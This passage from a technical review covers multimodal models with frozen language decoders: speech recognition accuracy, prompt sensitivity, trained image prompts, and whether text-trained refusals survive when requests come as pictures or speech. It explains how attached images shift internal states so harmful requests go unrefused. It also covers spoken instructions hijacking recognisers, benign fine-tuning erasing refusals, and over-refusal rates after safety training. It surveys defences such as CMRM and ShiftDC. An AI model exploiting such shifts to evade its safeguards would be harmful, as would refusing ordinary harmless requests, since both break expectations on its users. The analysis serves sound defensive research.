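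How often the system answered depended heavily on the form of the question. When told to pick the right topic by number from a list of seven, it replied with a number 81.3% of the time. When given an open question about the topic, it answered on at most 16% of recordings, whichever projector was used.

A reply of the right form was often wrong, though. Averaged so that every topic counts equally, accuracy was 23.2%, where guessing gives 14.3%. The same decoder reached 71.5% when it read the correct transcripts. In Swahili, the system answered 99.6% of the topic questions with an accuracy of 17.1%, so an operator who checked only that the replies looked right would have been badly misled. (The yes/no question can't show whether the projector loses information, because the decoder did no better than chance on it even with text.)

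Accuracy rose to 52.5% when the system first transcribed the recording and then answered from its own transcript. The projected vectors therefore carried enough information for the decoder to transcribe the words, but it mostly couldn't answer from the vectors directly. With a projector trained only on transcripts, asking for a transcript first and then an answer is safer.

### Ten prompts for one speech recogniser

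People who build speech recognisers usually pick one instruction before training and keep it. In *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice matters in SLAM-ASR.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity*, designed SLAM-ASR to be as simple as possible. The version that Burdisso and colleagues used has a frozen WavLM-large encoder, which produces 50 feature vectors per second of audio. The system joins every five vectors into one long vector. A small nonlinear network with about 19 million weights, the only part that is trained, then turns each long vector into a projected vector for the frozen decoder, Vicuna-7B.

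Burdisso and colleagues tried nine written instructions and an empty prompt on four datasets, one of which has an easy and a hard test set. For each prompt and dataset they trained a separate projector. The table gives the lowest and highest word error rates among the nine written instructions:

| Test recordings | Nine instructions, % | Empty prompt, % | Nine instructions with prompt projector, % |
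|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-centre calls | 11.81–13.00 | 12.75 | 11.23–12.43 |
| Telephone conversations | 25.26–29.26 | 27.00 | 24.73–26.52 |
| Meetings | 13.36–13.86 | 13.88 | 12.74–13.42 |
| Audiobooks, easy | 2.72–3.09 | 2.84 | 2.28–2.61 |
| Audiobooks, hard | 5.30–5.85 | 5.40 | 4.79–5.15 |

No single instruction was best on all five test sets. "Transcribe speech to text", the wording in SLAM-ASR's released code, was the worst instruction on all five and did worse than an empty prompt on four. A recogniser can work without any instruction because, as in BLSP, the projected vectors also act as a command to transcribe.

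The last column adds a prompt projector, a second small network that transforms the embeddings of the instruction before the decoder receives them. Burdisso and colleagues trained it last, with everything else frozen, and it lowered the error rate in 44 of 45 comparisons. They also conclude that it makes the choice of instruction matter less. The gap between the best and worst instructions narrowed clearly for telephone conversations, from 4.0 points to 1.8, but stayed at 1.2 for contact-centre calls and widened slightly for meetings. They further conclude that the worst instruction with the projector beats the best one without it, but their results support this only for audiobooks.

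Each of these models always receives the same instruction, so the prompt projector always produces the same vectors. In effect, training the projector is a way of training a soft prompt. It also adds a further round of training. Burdisso and colleagues report no control in which the speech projector trained for longer, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

Each prompt had its own trained model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an operator changes the wording after training. Ma and colleagues came a little closer to testing this with a version of SLAM-ASR that drew its instruction at random from a set of ten, in both training and testing. Its error rate on easy audiobooks was 5.90%, compared with 2.58% for one short fixed instruction. An operator who expects to reword requests should probably use response matching, because Xie and colleagues found that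 it made their system follow most reworded requests.

### Editing the state of an upstream model

The upstream model can represent a market instead of encoding sounds or pictures. In *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, Niimi (2026) connected a model of the smartphone market to a frozen GPT-2, which wrote product reviews. Niimi claims that the upstream "world model" determines the content of the text and the language model contributes only the wording.

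The system works in four steps:

1. A program encodes a customer and a purchase as 160 yes-or-no values, covering the brand, price tier, star rating and facts such as whether the customer has bought before.
2. A deep Boltzmann machine computes its hidden activations from these values. It is a network trained without labels to assign low "energy" to combinations that are common in the data.
3. The projector turns the activations into 16 vectors at GPT-2's input.
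4. GPT-2 receives these vectors, followed by a short text prompt, and writes the review.

Niimi changed one value at a time, 500 times each, and measured the sentiment of the resulting reviews with a word-counting program that gives scores from −1 to 1:

| Change in the world model | Sentiment before | Sentiment after |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars to one star | 0.845 | −0.005 |
| Highest price to lowest | 0.539 | 0.525 |
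| Apple to Samsung | 0.494 | 0.490 |

The reviews clearly follow the star rating. Scores for real one-star reviews cluster around 0.75 and −0.75, and the edited reviews had a similar spread, so their average near zero doesn't mean they became neutral.

The other two rows show much less. Only sentiment was measured, and a system that ignored price and brand entirely would give the same result. Niimi takes these rows as evidence that an edit changes only what it should, since a lower price or another brand need not make a review less favourable. Counting how many reviews mention Samsung after the brand change would be a better test.

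A more basic problem with the claim that content comes from upstream is that the text prompt also supplies some of it. Niimi describes this prompt as formatting, but it gives GPT-2 the product's name, price, average rating and an example review. It is unclear whether the name and price in the prompt changed along with the world model. If they didn't, GPT-2 received contradictory information about the brand.

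GPT-2 also adds its own content. One generated one-star review includes a complaint that the phone lacks functions the writer had been asking for, a detail the customer's profile could not have specified. Frozen's answer about the Wright brothers is an even clearer example of the decoder supplying a fact.

The world model did improve the text. It lowered the average loss on real reviews from 3.59, for GPT-2 with only the text prompt, to 3.32, which makes each token about 31% more probable on average (e^0.27 ≈ 1.31). A projector that received the 160 values directly, without the Boltzmann machine, lowered the loss only to 3.52, which makes each token about 7% more probable.

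The operator can also check the energy score before generating any text. Moving an Apple phone from the premium to the entry price tier raised the energy by 22%, while moving a minor brand's phone from the middle tier to the entry tier lowered it by 1%. Changing five stars to one, with everything else fixed, raised the energy by about 10%. Editing a single value can therefore produce a combination that the world model scores as unusual.

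### A separate signal for emotion

Response matching on transcripts removes tone of voice. *FreezeEmpath* (Hong, Zhou and Feng, 2026) keeps the tone by sending it to the decoder separately. The chatbot uses Whisper's encoder and a frozen decoder, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A projector trained by response matching passes the words to the decoder. An emotion extractor condenses the encoder's features for the whole recording into a single vector, which the system places after the words, where a written label such as "sad" would otherwise go.

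Hong and colleagues first trained the extractor on about 110,000 recordings with emotion labels, so that the decoder could name the emotion. They then taught the system to act on it:

1. Take a spoken instruction with its transcript, and assign it an emotion at random.
2. Give the frozen decoder the transcript with the emotion stated in words, and save its answer.
3. Replace the transcript with the projected speech, and the emotion word with the extractor's vector for some other recording that expresses that emotion.
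4. Update the extractor to make the saved answer more probable.

This needs no recordings of emotional conversations. The random pairing also means the words seldom reveal the emotion, so the extractor has to supply it. Without this second stage, the system recognised emotions slightly better (71.8% against 70.1%), but its empathy score was lower (6.64 against 7.63). A decoder that can name an emotion from a vector therefore doesn't necessarily respond to that emotion.

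To test whether answers follow the signal, Hong and colleagues gave the decoder the transcripts of 400 spoken instructions and varied only the emotion input. GPT-4o graded the answers:

| Emotion input | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor's vector | 8.74 | 7.67 |
| Random written label | 7.88 | 6.03 |
| Correct written label | 8.79 | 8.21 |

Because the words stayed the same, the differences must come from the emotion input. The extractor achieved about three quarters of the improvement in empathy that a correct label gives over a random one. But a random label is often wrong and can mislead the decoder, as the drop in quality suggests. The improvement over using no emotion signal, which wasn't tested, is therefore probably smaller.

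This arrangement lets an operator correct a wrongly detected emotion by overwriting the extractor's vector with a written label. It covers only five emotion categories (neutral, happy, sad, angry and surprised), and other qualities of a voice, such as age, would need separate signals.

### An image trained to act as a prompt

An image can also steer a model on tasks unrelated to pictures. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) trained the pixels of a single picture, which the operator then attaches to every text request. They used models of 0.8 to 2 billion weights that could already process images, and kept both encoder and decoder fixed. In each training step, the model answers a batch of questions with the picture attached, and a program scores the answers. Gradients then pass back through the fixed weights to update the pixels, making higher-scoring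 answers more probable. The picture becomes 64 to 81 projected vectors, so it acts like a soft prompt that passes through the encoder.

Chudoba and colleagues tested four models on five benchmarks, including school mathematics and software tool use. The trained picture did significantly better than text alone in 18 of the 20 combinations. Compared with a soft prompt and LoRA, it came first in 3, second in 7 and last in 10. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the smallest model's score from 55.6% to 59.4%, while the soft prompt reached 56.8% and LoRA 56.2%. The same picture before training lowered the score to 32.8%.

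Some of the benefit came from the format of the answers. When the scoring program accepted only exact answers, the trained picture beat text alone in seven of the eight combinations with numerical answers. When Chudoba and colleagues scored format more leniently, it beat text alone in five.

Text-only tests can fail to predict how a model behaves when a picture is attached. In the controls, with the same weights and questions, Qwen3.5-2B scored 73.7% on GSM8K from text alone but only 0.6% with a picture of random noise attached. With the noise, it copied the answer template literally instead of filling it in, although the last number in its output was still correct 81.4% of the time.

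A trained picture also doesn't work on other models, even those from the same family. Enlarging it to 512 by 512 pixels lowered average accuracy by 22 to 39 points across three models. Saving it as an ordinary high-quality JPEG lowered average accuracy by 4 to 34 points, because the format averages colours over neighbouring pixels. A website that compresses uploaded images could therefore disable the steering without any error message. Anyone else who can attach a picture can steer the model in the same way, which could affect what it refuses to do.

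### Replacing the encoder

Ma and colleagues kept Vicuna-7B fixed and trained a new projector for each of many speech encoders. On easy audiobooks, the word error rate was 7.07% with the smallest Whisper encoder, 2.58% with a large one and 1.94% with the best encoder, a version of HuBERT with almost a billion weights. When they fed the projector simple measurements of the sound's frequencies instead of an encoder's features, the error rate was 68.95%.

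So the same decoder can be part of a very good recogniser or a useless one. But the HuBERT encoder behind the best result had already trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech from the same audiobook collection, and without that training it scored 4.29%. Choosing an encoder by its score on one kind of recording may favour one specialised in that kind.

Training the new projector takes little compute. According to *SLAM-LLM* (2026), one pass over 1,000 hours of speech takes about four hours on four A100 graphics processors. Testing the new system will probably take more work, because only its behaviour on text alone stays the same, and measurements made with the old encoder no longer describe how it handles recordings.

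### Recordings unlike the training data

Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR*, tested SLAM-ASR on recordings from outside its training data. They compared it with a conventional recogniser built from the same WavLM encoder and one linear layer, trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A CTC recogniser assigns a letter or a blank to each short slice of audio and merges the repeats, so it can't write more letters than there are slices.

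Each cell gives the word error rate of the conventional recogniser first and SLAM-ASR second:

| Trained on | Audiobooks, % | Telephone conversations, % | Contact-centre calls, % | Common Voice, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (960 hours) | 2.6 / 2.6 | 38.5 / over 100 | 31.8 / 69.7 | 26.2 / 51.5 |
| Telephone conversations (12.5 hours) | 15.9 / 61.8 | 25.9 / 35.5 | 30.5 / 44.5 | 48.9 / over 100 |
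| Contact-centre calls (48 hours) | 17.1 / 60.4 | 37.2 / over 100 | 17.0 / 13.8 | 44.1 / 67.7 |

Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers with many accents, was used here only for testing. SLAM-ASR did worse in all nine combinations where the test recordings came from a different source than the training data. When the source was the same, it was sometimes as good or better, so a builder who tested only on audiobooks would not have seen this weakness.

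A recogniser's error rate can exceed 100% only if it adds words. If the reference has ten words, a recogniser can get wrong or omit at most ten of them. A recogniser that transcribes all ten correctly and then repeats a three-word phrase five times adds 15 words, so its error rate is 150%. Kumar and colleagues found that invented words, including repetitions and unrelated text, caused most of the extreme results.

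Small changes to familiar recordings also increased errors. When Kumar and colleagues slowed the audiobooks to half speed, SLAM-ASR's error rate rose to nearly 12%, while the conventional recogniser performed much better. Speeding them up affected both systems about equally. Kumar and colleagues suggest that slow speech gives the decoder too many vectors per word. However, halving the speed also doubles the length, and SLAM-ASR's errors rose steadily once a recording exceeded about 30 seconds, so length may be a separate risk and could explain part of the result.

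Background chatter at 20 decibels below the speech (a hundredth of its power) made SLAM-ASR substantially less accurate but barely affected the conventional recogniser. Music also reduced SLAM-ASR's accuracy more than the conventional recogniser's.

With LoRA added to the decoder, the system trained on contact-centre calls had an error rate of 11.6% on those calls, down from 13.8%. On audiobooks its error rate fell from 60.4% to 22.5%, which closes most of the gap to the conventional recogniser's 17.1%. However, the text-only guarantee doesn't hold while LoRA is loaded. Kumar and colleagues report this result for only one pair of datasets, and they had to switch to more precise arithmetic to get LoRA to train. They don't report the frozen version at that precision, so some of the gain may come from the higher precision rather than from LoRA.

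### How much of the gap is due to freezing

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frozen decoder. Kumar and colleagues don't state whether they trained the conventional recogniser's encoder or only its linear layer. WavLM learned from audio without transcripts, and it seems unlikely that a single linear layer could turn its features into text with a 2.6% error rate, so they probably trained the encoder too. In that case, training could adjust more than 300 million weights in the conventional recogniser but only the 19 million in SLAM-ASR's projector.

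The two also generate text differently. A language model, frozen or not, can keep producing words that no longer correspond to the audio, and CTC largely prevents this. Some of the invented words may therefore come from using a language model at all.

Kumar and colleagues also trained with the instruction that Burdisso and colleagues later found to be the worst of nine. With the same instruction, encoder and decoder, Burdisso and colleagues got an error rate of 29.26% on telephone conversations, compared with 35.5% in the earlier study, but they trained for five passes over the data instead of three and used a different number format. With the best instruction, their error rate was 25.26%, slightly better than the conventional recogniser's 25.9%. SLAM-ASR's disadvantage on familiar telephone speech may therefore have been mostly due to the training set-up. Nobody has repeated the tests on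 mismatched recordings with the better instruction.

In *Speech LLMs in Low-Resource Scenarios*, Fong, Matassoni and Brutti (2025) partially replicated this result in Italian. They trained SLAM-ASR projectors on Common Voice and tested them on both Common Voice and Fleurs, a different set of read sentences. With 200 hours of training data, the error rate was 6.4% on Common Voice and 13.2% on Fleurs. The complete Whisper model, which uses the same encoder with its own decoder, had error rates of 7.1% and 5.8%.

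The encoder's features were therefore good enough for an error rate of about 6% on Fleurs, so the extra errors must come from the projector and the language model. This avoids the uncertainty about the encoder in Kumar and colleagues' study. But Whisper had trained on far more varied speech, so Fleurs probably differed less from its training data.

Fong and colleagues also found that the choice of decoder can matter more on unfamiliar recordings than on familiar ones. The results above are for EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion weights. With Salamandra, a decoder of similar size, the error rate was only slightly higher on Common Voice (7.7%) but was 65.7% on Fleurs. LoRA helped less than in the earlier study, reducing EuroLLM's error rate on Fleurs from 16.3% to 13.8% with 100 hours of training data. More varied training also helped. When only 10 hours of Italian were available, a projector first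 trained on English audiobooks had an error rate of 16.1% on Fleurs, compared with 35.2% for one trained from scratch.

*FastTurn* (2026) describes a system that detects when a speaker has finished talking. Its comparison uses the same encoder throughout and trains only the projector into the language model. On English audiobooks, the error rate was 14.09% with a small two-layer projector, 5.56% with a four-layer transformer, and 7.06% with CTC decoding. On two Chinese test sets, CTC did better than every version with the language model. A weak projector can therefore cause much of a gap that might otherwise be blamed on the frozen language model.

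The pattern can reverse when the encoder and decoder are both trained. In *LLMs and Speech*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) trained such systems on 25,000 hours of speech and compared them with a traditional design, in which a CTC recogniser and a separate language model each score the possible transcripts. On recordings like the training data, the traditional design had the lower error rate (5.73% against 6.13% with a 7-billion-weight model). On a wider set of tests, the system that fed audio into the language model had the lower average error rate, mainly because it did better on unfamiliar recordings. So giving a language model speech as input vectors doesn't inherently make it perform poorly on new material. We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from training the decoder, because the encoder was trained too and the amount of data was much larger.

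Invented words remained a problem even there. Schmitt and colleagues found that a few runaway repetitions often caused most of the added words. When they combined the language model's scores with those of a CTC recogniser during transcription, their smallest model's error rate fell from 6.88% to 6.14%. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) also reports that added words dominated the errors on unfamiliar meeting recordings, and that reinforcement learning reduced them. Using CTC scores better suits a system whose decoder must stay frozen, since the method works outside the decoder.

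### Predicting the output from a transcript

The simplest way to predict what the system will do with a recording is to give its decoder the transcript and see what it writes. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model and found that the two behave much alike in most uses. The speech models did worse than the cascades under heavy noise. Where they had been ahead on clean recordings, they fell behind by up to 7.6% when the noise was as loud as the speech.

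This is encouraging for systems trained by response matching, which aims at exactly that agreement. It doesn't hold for a projector trained only to transcribe, as the topic questions of Rios and colleagues show, and testers can't rely on it for unfamiliar recordings. They should therefore run the same questions through the speech and transcript versions, on recordings from the place where the system will be used, and count how often the answers agree. The sample should include long recordings, slow speakers and background voices. The average error rate is a poor summary because a few runaway outputs can dominate it.

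Some failures have no counterpart in the transcript test. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes recognisers that translate speech they should transcribe, leave out large parts of it, or carry out an instruction spoken in the recording. In the last case, the speaker has control that the operator meant only the written instruction to have.

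## Whether refusals learned on text carry over to other inputs

Developers mostly use written examples to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Freezing the decoder leaves those refusals unchanged for text-only requests. When a picture accompanies the request, or the user speaks it, whether the model refuses depends on how the projected vectors affect the decoder's internal state, and results vary widely. One speech system with a frozen decoder refused 98% of harmful spoken requests, while two image systems with frozen decoders refused almost nothing. However, most studies that report a loss of refusals tested systems whose builders had also fine-tuned the decoder, so the loss can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

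### How a picture can stop a refusal from starting

The decoder computes the first word of its answer from its internal vector at the last position of the input. In that vector, harmful and harmless requests tend to differ along one direction. Suppose harmful written requests lie around +3 on this direction, harmless ones lie around −3, and the decoder refuses anything above 0. If attaching a picture shifts every vector by −4 along this direction, harmful requests land around −1 and the decoder answers them, even though its weights haven't changed. It still answers harmless requests, which land around −7, so tests that use only harmless requests would not detect the problem.

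Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for such a shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a fine-tuned decoder, and MiniGPT-4, whose published recipe trains only a projector and leaves the decoder frozen. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal vector. With a written description in place of the picture, the classifier was right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. With the actual picture, it labelled about 70% of the harmful requests as harmless.

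Pictures also blur the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so a shift can't be the whole explanation. If pictures only moved every vector by the same amount, a new classifier trained on requests with pictures would separate the two groups as well as before, but it was right only about 65% of the time. The blurring may happen because the decoder recognises harmful content less well in a picture than in a description.

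### CMRM: undoing the shift

Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured how much a picture matters when the request doesn't depend on it. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests with harmless pictures, and had another language model judge the answers. All three systems they tested follow the LLaVA approach, which fine-tunes the decoder in its second stage. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, followed by accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions:

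| Model | Text only | With picture | With blank picture | With picture, after CMRM | ScienceQA before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 3.2 | 68.0 → 66.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 0.8 | 73.1 → 72.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 1.5 | 66.7 → 66.1 |

Within each row, the same weights produced all the answers, so the presence of a picture must have caused the difference. The picture's content hardly mattered, since a blank picture did about as much harm.

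The experiment doesn't establish that an unmodified decoder would react the same way. LLaVA's second stage trains the decoder on many pictures with questions and helpful answers, so the decoder may have learned to treat a picture as a cue to answer. A frozen decoder can't learn this, but a projector might still learn to produce vectors with the same effect, much as the projector trained on transcripts in BLSP made its decoder transcribe regardless of the instruction.

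CMRM (cross-modality representation manipulation), the correction that Liu and colleagues propose, estimates the shift and reverses it while the model runs. For an internal vector h, it computes

h′ = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

where h_text is the vector for the request alone, h_blank is the vector for the request with a meaningless picture, and α sets the strength. (The paper's final formula has the opposite sign, which contradicts its own derivation.) The version in the table computes the difference separately for each request. A cheaper version, which uses one direction for a whole dataset, left LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5.4% unsafe answers.

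On a second set of 330 harmful prompts, CMRM reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.6%, well below the 12.7% rate for text alone. CMRM therefore probably makes the model more likely to refuse in general, in addition to reversing the effect of the picture.

CMRM reduced unsafe answers much less in an independent test. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) applied it to a LLaVA-1.5-7B model whose decoder had been trained with LoRA. Averaged over seven test conditions, the share of unsafe answers fell from 50.4% to 45.2%, and in one condition it rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. Yang and colleagues used harder requests and a different judge, so the near-complete recovery on VLSafe may not hold for other kinds of request.

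### ShiftDC: removing only the part that affects refusal

A picture is supposed to change the decoder's internal state, since otherwise the decoder couldn't describe it. ShiftDC (activation shift disentanglement and calibration), by Zou and colleagues, therefore reverses the shift only along the direction s that separates harmful from harmless written requests:

h′ = h − [((h − h_text) · s) / ‖s‖²] s

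Here the system first generates a written description of the picture, and h_text comes from the same request with that description. In the earlier example, this would move the harmful request from −1 back to +3 and leave every other effect of the picture in place.

Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 categories of request. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, then the score on MM-Vet, a general test of questions about pictures. The entries on freezing follow each model's published recipe:

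| Model | Decoder frozen? | Text | Ordinary pictures, before → after | Pictures with writing, before → after | MM-Vet, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No | 49.2 | 45.4 → 38.0 | 69.3 → 39.7 | 30.5 → 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | No | 35.2 | 37.8 → 30.1 | 60.5 → 32.1 | – |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | Yes | 52.7 | 48.0 → 40.5 | 72.0 → 43.3 | 20.4 → 20.5 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | No | 46.6 | 43.3 → 37.1 | 69.0 → 41.7 | 33.9 → 33.7 |
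| Qwen-VL-7B | No | 49.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 | 74.4 → 45.4 | 40.9 → 39.7 |

With ordinary pictures, three of the five models gave slightly fewer harmful answers than with text, which doesn't fit a general loss of safeguards. The averages do hide differences between categories. For requests about illegal activity, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate rose from 10.2% with text to 25.1% with ordinary pictures, while for malware it fell from 59.6% to 18.8%. All five models did much worse when the picture contained writing, where the decoder has to read the words from projected vectors before it can recognise the request as harmful. (People can also craft inputs deliberately to defeat refusals, and results on ordinary requests don't indicate how often they would succeed.)

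ShiftDC brought every rate below the rate for text, so like CMRM it seems to do more than restore the original behaviour. MM-Vet scores fell by only 1.2 points at most, and false alarms on harmless requests rose by only 1.6 points at most. The figures for ordinary performance need some caution, though, because MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL scored almost the same on MME, another general test (1,481.4 and 1,481.5), which is odd for two models so far apart on MM-Vet.

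Neither correction changes the weights, but both overwrite internal vectors partway through the decoder. With a picture attached, the decoder therefore no longer computes its original function, as with Flamingo's inserted layers. As with LoRA, an operator can turn the correction on when a picture is present and leave it off otherwise.

### Corrections made during training or at the input

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), describes an attempt to prevent the mismatch during training. They collected 20,531 images of subjects such as guns, alcohol and pornography, captioned them with another model, and asked each system to describe the harmful content. They counted a refusal as a success, although it is debatable whether a model should refuse to describe a bottle of beer. With the seven categories weighted equally, LLaVA-1.6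 refused 33.0% of the captions but 0.9% of the images, and Qwen-VL-Chat refused 74.6% of the captions but 4.6% of the images. Both systems have fine-tuned decoders.

Xu and colleagues' method, text-guided alignment, also runs each image's caption through the decoder during training. An extra loss term trains the projector to make the image's average internal vector similar to the caption's in every layer. The system also retrieves a related caption from a large collection and adds it to the input as text. With the same Mistral decoder as LLaVA-1.6, it refused 21.2% of the harmful images. Ordinary performance didn't drop, and the system scored 71.7 on ScienceQA, compared with 67.9 for a LLaVA-1.5 that Xu and colleagues trained with the same data and decoder.

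Adding retrieved captions to LLaVA-1.5 barely helped, so the captions alone don't explain the gain. But Xu and colleagues froze the decoder only in the first stage and trained all the weights in the second, so we don't know how well the method would work with a frozen decoder.

Yang and colleagues propose ReGap, which fits a frozen decoder better because it acts while only the projector is training. It adds a penalty for the average squared distance between every projected vector and every token embedding in the caption. The researchers found that the gap between image and text vectors already exists at the end of the projector-only stage. Across a handful of models, the size of this gap had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate of unsafe answers after all training was complete.

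They describe this as fine-grained matching, but the algebra doesn't support that. For a projected vector v and token embeddings t₁ to tₙ with average t̄,

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖v − tᵢ‖² = ‖v − t̄‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − t̄‖²

With the embeddings fixed, the last term is constant. The penalty therefore pulls every image patch towards the caption's average embedding and does not reward matching a patch to the right word.

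The penalty still reduced the average rate of unsafe answers in two models with changed decoders, from 50.4% to 44.8% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 39.5% to 30.6% in ShareGPT4V. In MiniGPT-4, the rate fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. LLaVA's average score on ten ordinary benchmarks dropped from 49.6 to 48.5. Applying the penalty deeper in the decoder worked less well, whereas Ye and colleagues found that it worked better for spoken question answering. The best place to align the vectors may depend on whether the builder is trying to preserve refusals or reasoning.

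A builder can also change the image and leave the projector and decoder as they are. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the image and surrounds it with a border, which is trained by gradients passed through the model so that harmful and harmless requests lie further apart inside the decoder. The model's weights stay fixed during this training, but the decoders of the models used, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B, had already been trained on images.

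Zhang and colleagues report stronger resistance to harmful requests than with earlier methods that change only the input, but the border reduced performance on ordinary tasks. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, LLaVA's score fell from 69.8 to 63.6 and Qwen2-VL's from 83.0 to 75.2. Part of that drop may come from the written safety instruction they use with the border. They also report that the border works on other models without retraining, unlike the pictures trained by Chudoba and colleagues.

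### When training changes the decoder

Fine-tuning can remove refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed unsafe text and images from LLaVA's training data, then used the filtered data to train Llama 2 Chat 7B to accept images, updating all of its weights. The share of harmful answers to harmful written requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. With images, it reached 96.2%.

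The first of those results can't come from projected vectors, because the input contained none. It comes from damage to the decoder, which freezing prevents. The 96.2% reflects both this damage and any effect the images had, and the experiment didn't include a frozen decoder to separate the two.

Further training on safety examples repaired most of the damage. Harmful answers fell below 1% on both text and images, but the model refused 73.2% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 19.6%. The original Llama 2 Chat had refused 68.0% of them. Mixing the safety examples into the image training avoided this over-refusal but left harmful answers to written requests at 44.8%. The paper recommends averaging the weights of a safe model and a capable one instead.

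Some fine-tuned decoders still refuse harmful text requests. Xu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat refused harmful text almost as often as their original language models, and Liu and colleagues' two LLaVA models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 2% of VLSafe's requests when no picture was attached. These results may differ from Lee and colleagues' because Lee and colleagues included prompts written to get around refusals. On Liu and colleagues' second set, which consists of such prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of text-only requests, as noted above. Retesting only on plain harmful text can therefore miss damage from fine-tuning.

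*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, by Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), keeps the audio encoder fixed and trains the decoder with LoRA on harmless spoken questions, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In the worst case, where these questions were the ones closest in meaning to harmful requests, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers to harmful spoken requests rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. A random sample of the same size raised the rate only to 5.4%, but a larger one raised it to 32.7%. The encoder's output did not change, so the change in the decoder caused the entire increase. A written safety instruction brought the rate close to zero, which suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests.

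### What remains for frozen decoders and images

Three of the image systems in these studies had frozen decoders, going by their published recipes: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. The first two did very badly in Xu and colleagues' test, refusing 0.3% and 0.4% of the harmful images. InstructBLIP refused 22.8% of the captions. (Its rate on text differed by up to 2.5 points from that of the language model alone. Strict freezing should make the two identical, so the prompts, model versions or sampling probably differed slightly.)

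This could result from the training target rather than from the use of images. BLIP-2's projector was trained on captions, and the test asked for descriptions, so the vectors it produces may act as an instruction to describe.

For MiniGPT-4, the two studies disagree. Zou and colleagues found slightly fewer harmful answers with ordinary pictures than with text. Yang and colleagues found that 54.4% of answers were unsafe with pictures, compared with 26.1% when Vicuna-7B, a language model from the same family as MiniGPT-4's decoder, was given the requests as text. Yang and colleagues used different requests, and they classified answers with a trained judge instead of a list of phrases. They also had to retrain MiniGPT-4 without part of its training data, and the retrained model couldn't follow the instructions in two of their test sets.

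A frozen decoder can fail to refuse when a picture is attached, but these results don't establish how often. They come from 2023 designs with decoders from the Vicuna family, which refuse unreliably even with text alone. A decoder with stronger safeguards might keep more of them, or its refusal rate might fall further because it starts higher.

### Speech and response matching

Response matching trains the encoder side so that the decoder gives the same answer to a recording as to its transcript. In principle, this should also carry refusals over, because if the decoder refuses the transcript, that refusal becomes the target for the recording. Held, Li and colleagues (2024) used this method to build DiVA in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, keeping Llama 3 frozen. They trained it on about 3,500 hours of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and probably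 few of those sentences were harmful requests.

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceBench*, gave DiVA and other voice assistants the same 520 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech:

| System | Refused as text, % | Refused as speech, % |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| DiVA | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.9 | 57.5 |
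| VITA | 95.2 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5 | 11.4 |

DiVA is the clearest evidence that a frozen decoder's refusals can carry over to a new kind of input. LLaMA-Omni uses the same language model as the cascade, but its builders tuned that model further, and it follows written instructions much less well than the cascade does. It still refused nearly all harmful text, so a text test would not have shown that it refused less often in speech. Changing the decoder doesn't always cause this gap. Qwen2-Audio's training included fine-tuning and learning from preferences between answers, and it refused as often in speech as in text.

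DiVA's refusals carried over to speech better than many of its other abilities. On one set of multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 76.7% with text to 25.5% with speech, which is about the level of guessing. Length may explain part of the difference, since the harmful requests lasted 4.8 seconds on average and these questions lasted 18.9 seconds. The training target may also matter. Held and colleagues trained the projected vectors to be close to the transcript's token embeddings, and also to produce the same internal state as the transcript at the point where the decoder predicts the first token of its answer, which is usually where a refusal begins.

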